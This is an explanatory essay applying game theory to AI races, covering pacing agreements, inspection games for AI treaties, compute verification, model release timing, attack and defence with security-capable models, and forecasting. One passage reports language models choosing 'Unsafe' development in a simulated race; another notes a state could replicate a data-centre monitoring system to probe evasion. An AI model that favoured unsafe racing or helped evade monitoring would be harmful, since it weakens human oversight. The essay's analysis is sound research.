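In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow capability growth until safety research can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

The model's two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

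Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms keep level with safety research and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. We can reconstruct their two dividing lines from the extra profit growth a firm gets by going faster.

1. If both firms race instead of pacing, both move at speed 1 instead of g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the disaster rate is lower than this, racing is better for both, and pacing can't last.
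2. If the rival will race anyway, its progress hurts a firm's profits whatever the firm does. A firm that slows to g therefore gives up (1 − g)α of growth. Racing remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate is higher than this.
3. Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The disaster rate is the constant rate that would lower a firm's payoff from racing as much as the actual risk does, which may grow as the firms pull ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half speed and α is 2 and β is 1, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. The distance between them is (1 − g)β, so the range with two equilibria widens as a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

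With a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms that pace are each worth 0.400 per unit of current profit, while two that race are each worth 0.345. Both firms would therefore prefer that they both pace. But if a firm slightly ahead slows down to let a racing rival catch up, it is worth 0.340 instead of 0.345, so neither gains by slowing down alone.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between a firm's internal progress and the deployment that reveals it. With a constant disaster rate and the numbers above, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces would be worth 0.345 if the rival noticed at once and 0.417 if it never did. Since pacing is worth 0.400, firms can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower dividing line, no delay is short enough. At or above the upper line, pacing is an equilibrium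 however long the delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and neither firm knows whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At intermediate trust, improving detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and only further improvement restores it.

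### A forecast that rises with the danger

Whenever two sides would each match the other's choice, the game has a mixed equilibrium between its two pure ones. A forecaster might be tempted to use the mixed equilibrium's probabilities as a forecast.

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. A system causes doom with probability d, in which case both states get −9. If it is safe, the state that built it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. With d = 20 percent, one state's average payoffs are as follows.

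| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −2.6 |
| **Build** | −1 | −1.8 |

Building alone, for example, has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. A state that expects its rival to pause would rather pause too, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual pause and mutual building are both equilibria.

Let b be the probability that the rival builds. The expected payoff is −1 − 0.8b from building and −2.6b from pausing. These are equal when b = 5/9, so in the mixed equilibrium each state builds with a probability of about 56 percent. If the chance of doom is 50 percent, that probability rises to 8/9. In general, b = (10d − 1)/(9d), where d is the chance of doom.

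| Chance of doom | Chance that each state builds in the mixed equilibrium | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37% | 60% |
| 20% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

This is perverse as a forecast. Both states build for certain when the chance of doom is below 10 percent and almost never build when it is just above 10 percent, but they become more likely to build as the chance rises further. The reason is the same as in the pursuit. A higher chance of doom makes building less attractive, so a state stays indifferent only if its rival is more likely to build.

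As in the concert game, small departures from these odds grow. Suppose doom has a 20 percent chance. If each state thinks the other will build with a probability of 60 percent, building has an expected payoff of −1.48 and pausing −1.56, so both build. If each thinks the probability is 50 percent, the payoffs are −1.40 for building and −1.30 for pausing, so both pause. The tipping point is 5/9, or about 56 percent, so an observer would see both states building or both pausing, and almost never see each state steadily building 56 percent of the time.

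On this reading, a state builds only if it thinks the rival's chance of building is above the tipping point. Believing the rival is 60 percent likely to build is enough to start a race when the chance of doom is 20 percent, but that belief must reach almost 90 percent when the chance of doom is 50 percent. A pause can therefore survive more mistrust when the danger is greater.

Sorting games into types can miss changes in the tipping point. Suppose the penalty for losing the race is 3 instead of 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of doom is below 10 percent, because that threshold depends on what a state gets by building while its rival pauses. But at a 20 percent chance of doom, the tipping point falls from 56 to 38 percent. A pause is still possible here, but a greater fear of losing makes it easier to upset.

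A state that knows nothing about its rival might assume the rival is equally likely to build or pause. If both states choose their best response to that assumption, they reach the equilibrium that game theorists call risk-dominant. With the original payoffs, mutual pause is risk-dominant if the chance of doom is above about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, both states would be better off pausing, but building is the safer choice for a state that can't guess what its rival will do. Risk dominance is a reasonable way to choose between the equilibria when nothing else is known, but leaders usually know something about their rivals, which may matter more.

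### What an outsider does not know

An analyst can reasonably give odds even if both sides act on definite plans, because each side knows things the analyst doesn't. Abraham and colleagues list private information as something their model leaves out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied it in a 2024 model of how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

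The game above shows how private knowledge can affect a forecast. Suppose each state estimates the chance of doom from tests on systems it hasn't released. Each estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 40 percent, and each state trusts its own estimate and knows only the range of the other's. States with low estimates build and states with high ones pause, so we need to find the cut-off.

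1. If the rival builds with probability b, a state is indifferent when its estimate is 1/(10 − 9b). This is the tipping-point formula solved for d.
2. Since estimates are spread evenly up to 40 percent, the probability of building is the cut-off divided by 0.4.
3. Both statements hold if the cut-off is 15.2 percent, which makes b 38 percent, or if it is 29.2 percent, which makes b 73 percent. It is also an equilibrium for every state to build, whatever its estimate.

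The 73 percent figure is again a tipping point, the purified version of the mixed equilibrium. The 38 percent figure is stable because if states expected their rivals to build slightly more or less often, their responses would bring it back to 38 percent. It is also a forecast that 38 percent of states in this position would build, although no state chooses at random.

This forecast also moves in the right direction. If the estimates range from 0 to 80 percent, so that the typical state is more worried, the stable probability falls from 38 to 14 percent. An analyst who wants a probability for an AI race should therefore derive it from what the rivals privately know, not from the mixed equilibrium of the game without private knowledge.

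The equilibrium in which every state builds is also stable, so the analyst still has to judge which equilibrium the states are in. If the two states run similar tests, their estimates will tend to be high or low together, so multiplying their probabilities of pausing would understate the chance that both pause.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired paid online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 points,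 worth £2, compared with the one or two points available in a typical round.

A winner that had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

If we allow only players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, the game has the same structure as the race between states. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better against either type. At 60 and 90 percent, Safe is better against Safe players and Unsafe is better against Unsafe players, and a tipping point separates the two equilibria. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which successful strategies spread, and added players who open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The table compares these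 calculations with the behaviour of the 338 participants in the main analysis.

| Maximum risk | Tipping point, two simple strategies | Unsafe play, population model | Unsafe play, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 32% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 97% | 2% | 56% |

If read as a forecast, the mixed equilibrium predicts that Unsafe play triples as risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, while the population model, at its main setting, predicts that it almost disappears. Neither happened in the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted beforehand that participants would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. The 10 percent group, which they added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. A version of the population model with much more random behaviour came closer to the results, but they fitted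 it after the experiment.

The rival's last move had a stronger effect than the level of risk. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, after controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to play Unsafe more often. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played.

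These patterns fit a game in which both sides want to match each other. However, Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses that found them, and the statistical model accounts for only a small part of the variation from round to round. Unlike in most AI race models, the setback in the experiment could hit only a company that won or tied, so a company could avoid it by falling behind. In Tan's model, by contrast, the follower suffers the same disaster as the leader. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a competitor than to a shared catastrophe.

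### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano played it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

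An average across all these models would not describe any of them. Each model's play also varied much less than the human participants' play. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the players into eleven common patterns. The humans showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two. In the basic version of the game, it played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so an analyst who knew the model and the risk level could have predicted its move with near certainty.

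That certainty might not hold if the instructions changed. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and its choices could change when they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. In the prompts for other models, they described the company's executive on a six-step scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

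## Which decisions about AI give rivals a reason to be unpredictable?

In most models of the AI race, each side wants to match the other, so neither gains by hiding its choice. Rivals have a reason to be unpredictable when one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, because each then tries to outguess the other. For example, an inspector wants to visit only when there is something to find, and the inspected state benefits from cheating only when nobody looks. People who attack software and people who defend it are in a similar position. Two companies choosing release dates may also end up guessing about each other, but they would usually do better to announce their plans.

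### Inspections and violations

Suppose a state has agreed not to train more powerful models. Each month it can keep to the agreement or secretly violate it, and an inspector decides whether to visit. An undetected violation raises the state's payoff by 3 and lowers the inspector's by 20. A visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always finds and stops a violation, in which case the state loses 9.

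| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| **Inspector stays home** | 0, 0 | −20, 3 |

If the state complies, the inspector does better to stay home. The state should then violate, the inspector should then visit, and the state should then comply again. No pair of definite choices is stable, so we need the odds that make each side indifferent between its two options.

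1. If the inspector visits with probability p, violating is worth −9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 12p to the state, and complying is worth 0. These are equal when p is 25 percent.
2. If the state violates with probability v, visiting costs the inspector 1 and staying home costs 20v on average. These are equal when v is 5 percent.

In equilibrium, the inspector misses a violation in 3.75 percent of months. If each month is a separate draw, the chance of at least one attempted violation in a year is 46 percent, so these inspections keep violations rare but don't prevent them. If a visit finds only half of all violations, the inspector has to visit more often, 50 percent of the time, and the state also violates more often, 10 percent of the time.

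### Would a heavier penalty help?

Suppose the state loses 18 instead of 9 if the inspector finds a violation. Violating is now worth 3 − 21p, so the inspector visits with probability 1/7, or about 14 percent. As with Holmes and Moriarty, changing only one side's payoffs changes only the other side's odds, so the state still violates 5 percent of the time. Unseen violations rise slightly, from 3.75 to 4.3 percent of months.

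Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that the police respond to how much people speed, so it is a mistake to treat them like the weather. He calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" and also finds it in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations. The same logic implies that making inspectors keener to inspect changes only the other side's behaviour. If a visit costs 0.5 instead of 1, the inspector still visits 25 percent of the time, but violations fall to 2.5 percent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

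The claim depends on the penalty having no effect on the inspector's payoffs. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a case where it does have one, ticket checks on public transport when the company keeps the fines. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine. The company is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 2, a fine of 40 and a cost of 1 per check, the company checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent of them dodge. Doubling the fine halves both figures. The share who dodge falls because the company now collects twice as much from each dodger it catches.

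A heavier penalty under an AI agreement may increase violations, since sanctions often hurt those who impose them. Suppose finding a violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 5, in addition to the loss from the visit, because the inspector has to carry out the sanctions. The state then violates 6.7 percent of the time. If doubling the penalty also doubles the inspector's loss from sanctions, violations rise to 10 percent.

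In *A Refinement of the Inspection Game*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies of crime and found that severe punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than crime prevention programmes do. This result holds only if the authorities keep enforcement at the same level, so it only partly answers Tsebelis, who argues that they don't. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered other critics with two richer models, one in which the police and the public lack information about each other and one with more than two actions. Both led to his original result.

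Experiments support the critics more clearly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play 30 rounds each. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points each time. Each of the others could pay 5 points to inspect one possible thief and earned 10 for catching a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The equilibrium predicted that the heavier penalty would cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent.

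The heavier penalty reduced both inspections and theft, but inspectors cut back less than predicted. Compared with the equilibrium, there was too much inspection and too little theft when the penalty was heavy, and the reverse when it was light. As in Goeree and Holt's games, players responded to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents'. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. Analysts can therefore expect a heavier penalty to reduce violations somewhat, even where the equilibrium predicts no change.

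Another experiment casts doubt on whether people draw the inferences that the equilibrium requires. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) recruited 675 people for a game in which one player could take money intended for a charity. That player knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another player had chosen and usually paid for. When a player had chosen the penalty, heavier penalties came with higher detection rates, the reverse of Tsebelis's prediction. Potential takers expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty. The experiment is a weak test of the inspection game, because the money belonged to a charity and each group played only once, but it suggests that a state might not correctly infer a hidden inspection rate from the penalties in a treaty.

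### Announcing the rate

An inspector can avoid relying on such guesses by announcing the inspection rate in advance. Suppose the inspector commits to visiting 26 percent of the time and the state believes it. Violating then has an average payoff of −0.12 and complying has a payoff of 0, so the state always complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.26 because there are no violations.

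von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for inspection games in general and credits the idea to Michael Maschler's work of 1966. It is the same advantage that the officer had over the night guard when he could announce how often he would check. The inspector only has to commit to the equilibrium rate itself, or a hair above it, and the state complies with certainty instead of 95 percent of the time.

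When inspectors can commit to an announced inspection rate, a heavier penalty lets them deter violations with fewer inspections. If the state stands to lose 18, for example, an announced rate of 15 percent is enough to keep it compliant. Tsebelis's result therefore applies to inspectors who can't commit, but a treaty can be written for inspectors who commit to a rate in advance.

Commitment is difficult, though, because an inspector who expects full compliance saves 1 by skipping any visit. If the state suspects that the true inspection rate is 24 percent, it expects to gain 0.12 from each violation and will violate every time. At that rate the inspector would lose more than 15 a month on average. Von Stengel describes a solution in which a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds both sides can verify, determines when inspections happen. As with Holmes's hat, the odds can be public,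 but each result has to stay secret until the inspector arrives.

False alarms complicate this, because a state may face accusations even if it complies. In a second model, Avenhaus shows that with false alarms, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium if the two sides choose at the same time. The inspector can restore it by always inspecting and credibly announcing how sensitive the test will be.

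### Choosing the day

Treaties often specify a number of visits instead of a rate. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in four quarters, and finding a violation ends the game without any further penalty. In equilibrium, the visit is equally likely to come in each quarter. According to von Stengel's results, if the inspector commits to these odds, the state complies until the visit and can then violate safely for the rest of the year. Deciding at random each quarter whether to visit, with no limit on the total, would avoid this problem.

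Sometimes a violation can't be prevented, and the inspector can only try to find it quickly. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) studies a plant operator who will pollute at some point in the year and wants to avoid detection for as long as possible. The inspector can visit once, and a full audit at the end of the year finds everything. Neither side can choose a predictable date. If the operator always started on 1 May, the inspector would come just afterwards, but if the inspector always came then, the operator would wait until the visit was over.

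If the operator knows the inspection date, the inspector does best to come in the middle of the year, which lets the operator pollute for six months. If each visit is certain to find the pollution, the equilibrium, which Diamond had found in earlier work, has the inspector choose the date at random. When a fraction t of the year has passed, the probability that the visit has already happened is −ln(1 − t). This is 29 percent by the end of March, 69 percent by the end of June, and 100 percent by the middle of August. The operator starts polluting at once with a probability of 37 percent, and otherwise at a random time before the middle of August. The pollution then lasts 4.4 months on average.

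An analyst could use this distribution to forecast the date of an inspection. Surprisingly, it includes no inspections in the last four months of the year. By then a violation has probably already been running for a while, and the final audit is close enough that the operator would gain little by starting a violation that late.

### Watching data centres

Proposals for AI agreements combine several ways of catching violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from 2025.

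The draft lets a party demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another, and it also relies on states' own intelligence gathering and on whistleblowers. These measures reduce the number of visits needed. In the monthly game, if there is a 10 percent chance that an insider reports a given violation, an inspection rate of 17 percent deters violations as well as 25 percent did without whistleblowers.

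Random checks could also cover the computing itself. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that tap the network inside a data centre and record a cryptographic fingerprint of every piece of work the AI chips do. The operator keeps the full records, and the other side picks a random sample that the operator must submit to a secure check against the fingerprints. The other side picks the sample only after the fingerprints are recorded, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could hide violations in the rest of the records.

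Cankaya borrows a deterrence condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being detected exceeds the expected gain. With the payoffs above, that requires a 25 percent chance of detection. If the sample contains one record in a thousand and a check always recognises a violation, a violation that needs 288 separate pieces of work has a 25 percent chance of being detected. Training a large model secretly would need far more pieces of work. The weak point is the assumption that a failed check means cheating. A faulty chip can produce the same mismatch, and a state that can plausibly blame the hardware has less to fear.

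The amount of monitoring needed may also grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stock of computing power keeps growing. In its illustrative example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of the pause it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to respond. That makes a secret advance more tempting, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In the monthly game, if the gain from an unseen violation rose from 3 to 9, the inspector would have to visit 50 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

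Gan finds that both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs. Gan argues more generally that an inspection rate that works in the first year of an agreement may be too low in the third.

### When to release a model

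Now suppose two firms each have a new model ready. In each period, each firm can release its model or wait. A firm that releases alone gains 1 and the other gets 0. If both release at once, they split the attention and each loses 3. If both wait, they face the same choice in the next period.

Let r be the probability that the rival releases in a given period. Releasing is worth (1 − r) − 3r = 1 − 4r. Waiting is worth 0, because the firm gets 0 if the rival goes first and otherwise faces the same game again, which is also worth 0. The firm is therefore indifferent between releasing and waiting when r is 25 percent. The probability that at least one firm releases is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent. These probabilities are the same in every period, so they determine a distribution of release dates.

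| Period | First release comes in this period | First release has come by now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 68% |
| 3 | 14% | 82% |
| 4 | 8% | 90% |
| 5 | 4% | 94% |

The first release comes after 2.3 periods on average, and one time in seven it is a clash.

The game also has two equilibria in pure strategies, in which one firm releases immediately and the other waits. The firm that goes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, while both average 0 when they mix. If they tossed a coin to decide who goes first, each would average one half. The firms therefore have no reason to hide their plans. A firm that can credibly announce a date should do so, since its rival will then avoid that date. The mixed equilibrium describes firms that have failed to coordinate, so an analyst who sees a firm announce a date should stop using the 44 percent forecast.

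Rival firms have a reason to keep their release dates secret if one wants the dates to coincide and the other doesn't. For example, a large firm might want to release a model on the same day as a smaller rival to draw attention away from it. The large firm is then in Moriarty's position and the small one in Holmes's, so neither can safely let the other learn its date.

A period is the time during which neither firm can see and react to what the other has done, and its length matters as much as the payoffs. With the same odds in each period, there is a 90 percent chance of a release within four weeks if the two firms can respond to each other within a week, and within four days if they can respond within a day. An analyst therefore has to estimate the length of a period before giving any dates.

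As the periods become shorter, the first release comes almost immediately, but the one-in-seven chance of a clash remains. A continuous-time model can easily miss this chance because it does not let two firms react to each other at the same instant. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) extends continuous time to allow such reactions, partly to resolve problems left open by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 work on timing games.

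### Attack and defence after a release

When a firm releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software, attackers and defenders can both use it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a three-player game. An AI lab moves first and can release its model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers. The defender and the attacker then play a zero-sum game over 48 weekly rounds, in which the attacker's gain equals the damage to the defender.

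The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users install gradually. The attacker must find the flaw and work out how to use it. Each side takes one step a week, and the model's abilities determine how likely the step is to succeed. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week. For every possible state of progress, they draw up a table of the two sides' moves and find its minimax value, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for the pursuit. They then use that value in the tables for the week before.

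The attacker's path is shorter, and this matters more as models improve. We can estimate how long each side needs for a single flaw by adding the average waits for its steps. The attack frequencies in the table come from the full game.

| Who has which model | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a repair after | Attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks | 0.27 |
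| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.34 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.26 |

When both sides get a better model, the defender loses its small lead and attacks become more frequent, but the defender's losses still fall slightly, from the equivalent of 13.8 weeks of full damage with the oldest shared model to 13.2 with the newest. When only the defender gets the better model, it finishes before the attacker, and this head start cuts its losses to 9.5 weeks.

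Delaying the public release also hurts the lab. With two flaws and an assumed loss from delay, the lab does best with a 24-week head start, which reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview.

Unlike Holmes's 40 percent, these frequencies probably reflect the abilities of the AI models more than any deliberate randomizing. An attacker can strike only once it is ready, and how soon that happens depends mostly on whether its earlier steps succeeded. Unpredictability matters when there are several flaws and each side has to choose which one to work on without seeing the other's move that week. The lab has no reason to be unpredictable, since in the model both sides know how long the head start will last.

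The success rates are also rough. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, a head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than a frequency of 0.27 or a window of 24 weeks. The attack frequencies are an upper bound, because Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers want only to cause damage, while real attackers have costs.

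### Rivals who can run a copy

Attackers, defenders and inspectors increasingly use software agents, and a rival may be able to run a copy of an agent before facing it. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) study a game in which Bob sends a robot to play for him and Alice can give up some of her payoff to simulate it first. They distinguish between learning the probability of each move the robot could make and learning its next move.

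Suppose Alice can simulate the robot Bob sends to play rock, paper, scissors against her. If the robot picks each option a third of the time using an internal random number generator, learning those odds doesn't help her, but she wins every time if she can also predict the generator. Bob could instead pick at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. His overall odds would be the same, but simulating the robot he sends would reveal its move. To stay unpredictable, the robot has to make the random choice itself, after Alice has had her chance to examine it, using a source of randomness she can't reproduce.

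If Holmes drew a slip at home to choose a station and programmed an agent to go there, Moriarty could learn the station from a copy of the agent. The copy wouldn't help him if the agent made its own random draw at the equilibrium odds. But if the agent's odds were wrong, he could discover the error by running the copy a thousand times, and then exploit it.

This matters for language models because their choices are often far from random, and anyone can run copies of a model whose weights are public. Even if a model has the right odds, the software draws each word with numbers that usually come from a deterministic program, so a rival who knows the program's starting value and settings may be able to reproduce the draw. An agent that needs to be unpredictable should therefore get its random numbers from an outside source at the last moment. Inspectors face the same problem because, as Cankaya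 points out, a state could build a replica of the monitoring system and secretly test ways to evade it. The replica would reveal how often the system samples records, but not which ones it will pick next.

Unpredictability can also be a disadvantage. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' games, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot or walk away. If she walks away, both get 0. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each gets 20. If it steals, she loses 100 and Bob gets 100. If Alice can't simulate the robot, it would steal, so she walks away.

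Suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do. The game then has an equilibrium with the same structure as the inspection game's.

1. If Bob sends a robot that steals with probability s, lending blindly is worth 20 − 120s to Alice. Simulating first is worth 18 − 20s, because she walks away from a thief. These are equal when s is 2 percent.
2. A robot that cooperates always earns Bob 20. One that steals earns him 100 if Alice lends blindly and 0 if she simulates. These are equal when she lends blindly 20 percent of the time.

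Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20, so both do better than if she walked away. The share of thieves depends on the cost of simulation, just as violations depend on the cost of inspection.

If Alice can learn only the probability that the robot will cooperate, this equilibrium disappears. Bob can send a robot that cooperates just over five times in six, which is barely enough for her to lend after simulating it. Her expected profit from lending is then close to zero, which doesn't cover the 2 she would pay to simulate, so she doesn't simulate and walks away as before. Simulation helps again if she can also lend a smaller, safer amount, because Bob's robot then has to cooperate at least 88 percent of the time to get the full loan. A state or company that wants others to trust its agents may therefore prefer to make their choices predictable, even though it would want to hide them from an attacker.

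## How would an equilibrium forecast about AI be built and scored?

Suppose a forecaster is asked in October how likely an AI company is to start training its next model by the end of the year. She might answer 60 percent because she has solved a game between the company and its rival, and in the only equilibrium the company starts on time with that probability. She might also give that answer because she doesn't know how much the company fears an accident, or whether its new data centre will have power by then. Only the first forecast is an equilibrium probability, but a reader can't tell the two apart from the number alone.

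### Where the uncertainty comes from

A forecaster can be unsure what rivals will do for five different reasons.

- Mixing: the company may choose at random, as Holmes does when he draws from the hat.
- Private information: the company may have a definite reason that outsiders can't see, such as a failed security test.
- Unknown payoffs: the forecaster may not know how much the company gains by being first, or how much harm it expects from an accident.
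- Equilibrium selection: the game may have several equilibria, and she may not know which one the rivals are in.
- Technical chance: the company may decide to start and then fail to, for example because of faulty chips.

An equilibrium probability accounts for the uncertainty that comes from players mixing their strategies. It also accounts for private information if the analyst has modelled what the players know, as Harsanyi did. It leaves out uncertainty about the payoffs, which the analyst has to assume before calculating an equilibrium, about which equilibrium will be played if the game has several, and about events outside the players' strategies, such as faulty chips.

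Technical chance is hard to separate from strategic choices when the question is about disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of AI catastrophe depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and is not a fixed probability like that of a dice roll. If he is right, a forecaster needs a separate probability of disaster for each combination of moves, and can't just multiply the probability of a race by one constant.

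### Probabilities over ways of playing

*A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert 2018) proposes that an analyst assign probabilities to the mixed strategies that players might be using, just as scientists who measure something imperfectly report a range of values and how likely each is. She might think it fairly likely that Holmes goes to Dover 40 percent of the time, less likely that he tosses a fair coin, and just possible that he always gets out at Canterbury. Conventional theory allows only one set of odds, or a few. Wolpert objects that the rules and payoffs of a game can't justify ruling out the rest, since they don't show that the players are fully rational.

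An analyst who has to reduce her distribution to a single set of odds should choose them based on how she will use them. If her penalty grows with the square of her error, she should give the average of her distribution. If she gains only by naming the exact odds, she should give the most probable ones. Two analysts with the same beliefs about a game can therefore be right to publish different predictions.

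The average need not be an equilibrium, even if the analyst is certain that the players are in one. In the concert game, suppose she thinks it equally likely that both friends will go to Bach and that both will go to Stravinsky. Her forecast for each friend is then 50 percent for either concert. These forecasts are not an equilibrium, because a Bach lover who thought her friend equally likely to be at either concert would always go to Bach, where she would expect a payoff of 1 instead of one half. The analyst is still right to forecast 50 percent for each friend, but multiplying the two forecasts would put the chance that they meet at one half, when she is certain they will.

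Wolpert also proposes a way to choose the distribution, based on an idea from information theory. Among the strategies that fit what the analyst knows, his method favours those with more randomness, because they assume less. The most probable strategies are then often close to a quantal response equilibrium. He supports the method by citing its success in physics, where it predicts the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. That is weak support for using it on a handful of AI companies, and Wolpert warns that the quantal response approximation may be poor in small games. An analyst can accept his case for holding a distribution and still choose the probabilities another way, for example by looking at how similar rivalries turned out.

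### An invented forecast

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst wants to estimate the probability that a company will "race", meaning that it starts training its next model as soon as it can. She isn't sure which game the company is in, so she considers three.

| Game | Chance that this is the game | Chance of racing in it | Points added to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is best whatever the rival does | 30% | 100% | 30 |
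| Both racing, or both pacing, is stable | 50% | 70% | 35 |
| The only equilibrium is mixed | 20% | 60% | 12 |
| Total | 100% | | 77 |

Her forecast is 77 percent, and 12 of those points come from mixing. The 60 percent is an equilibrium probability, which she could calculate from the rival's payoffs, but the 70 percent is her judgement of which equilibrium the companies are in. She might base that judgement on their public statements or on what they did last year. Replacing the 70 percent with the mixed equilibrium of the same game would be a mistake, because that equilibrium is only a tipping point.

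Her 70 percent figure deserves the most work. Lowering it to 40 reduces the forecast by 15 points, while lowering the chance of racing in the mixed game from 60 to 50 percent reduces it by 2.

The 77 percent is also only the probability that the company decides to race. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a shortage of power or chips will stop it from starting on time, the probability that it starts on time is about 69 percent.

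### Scoring one event

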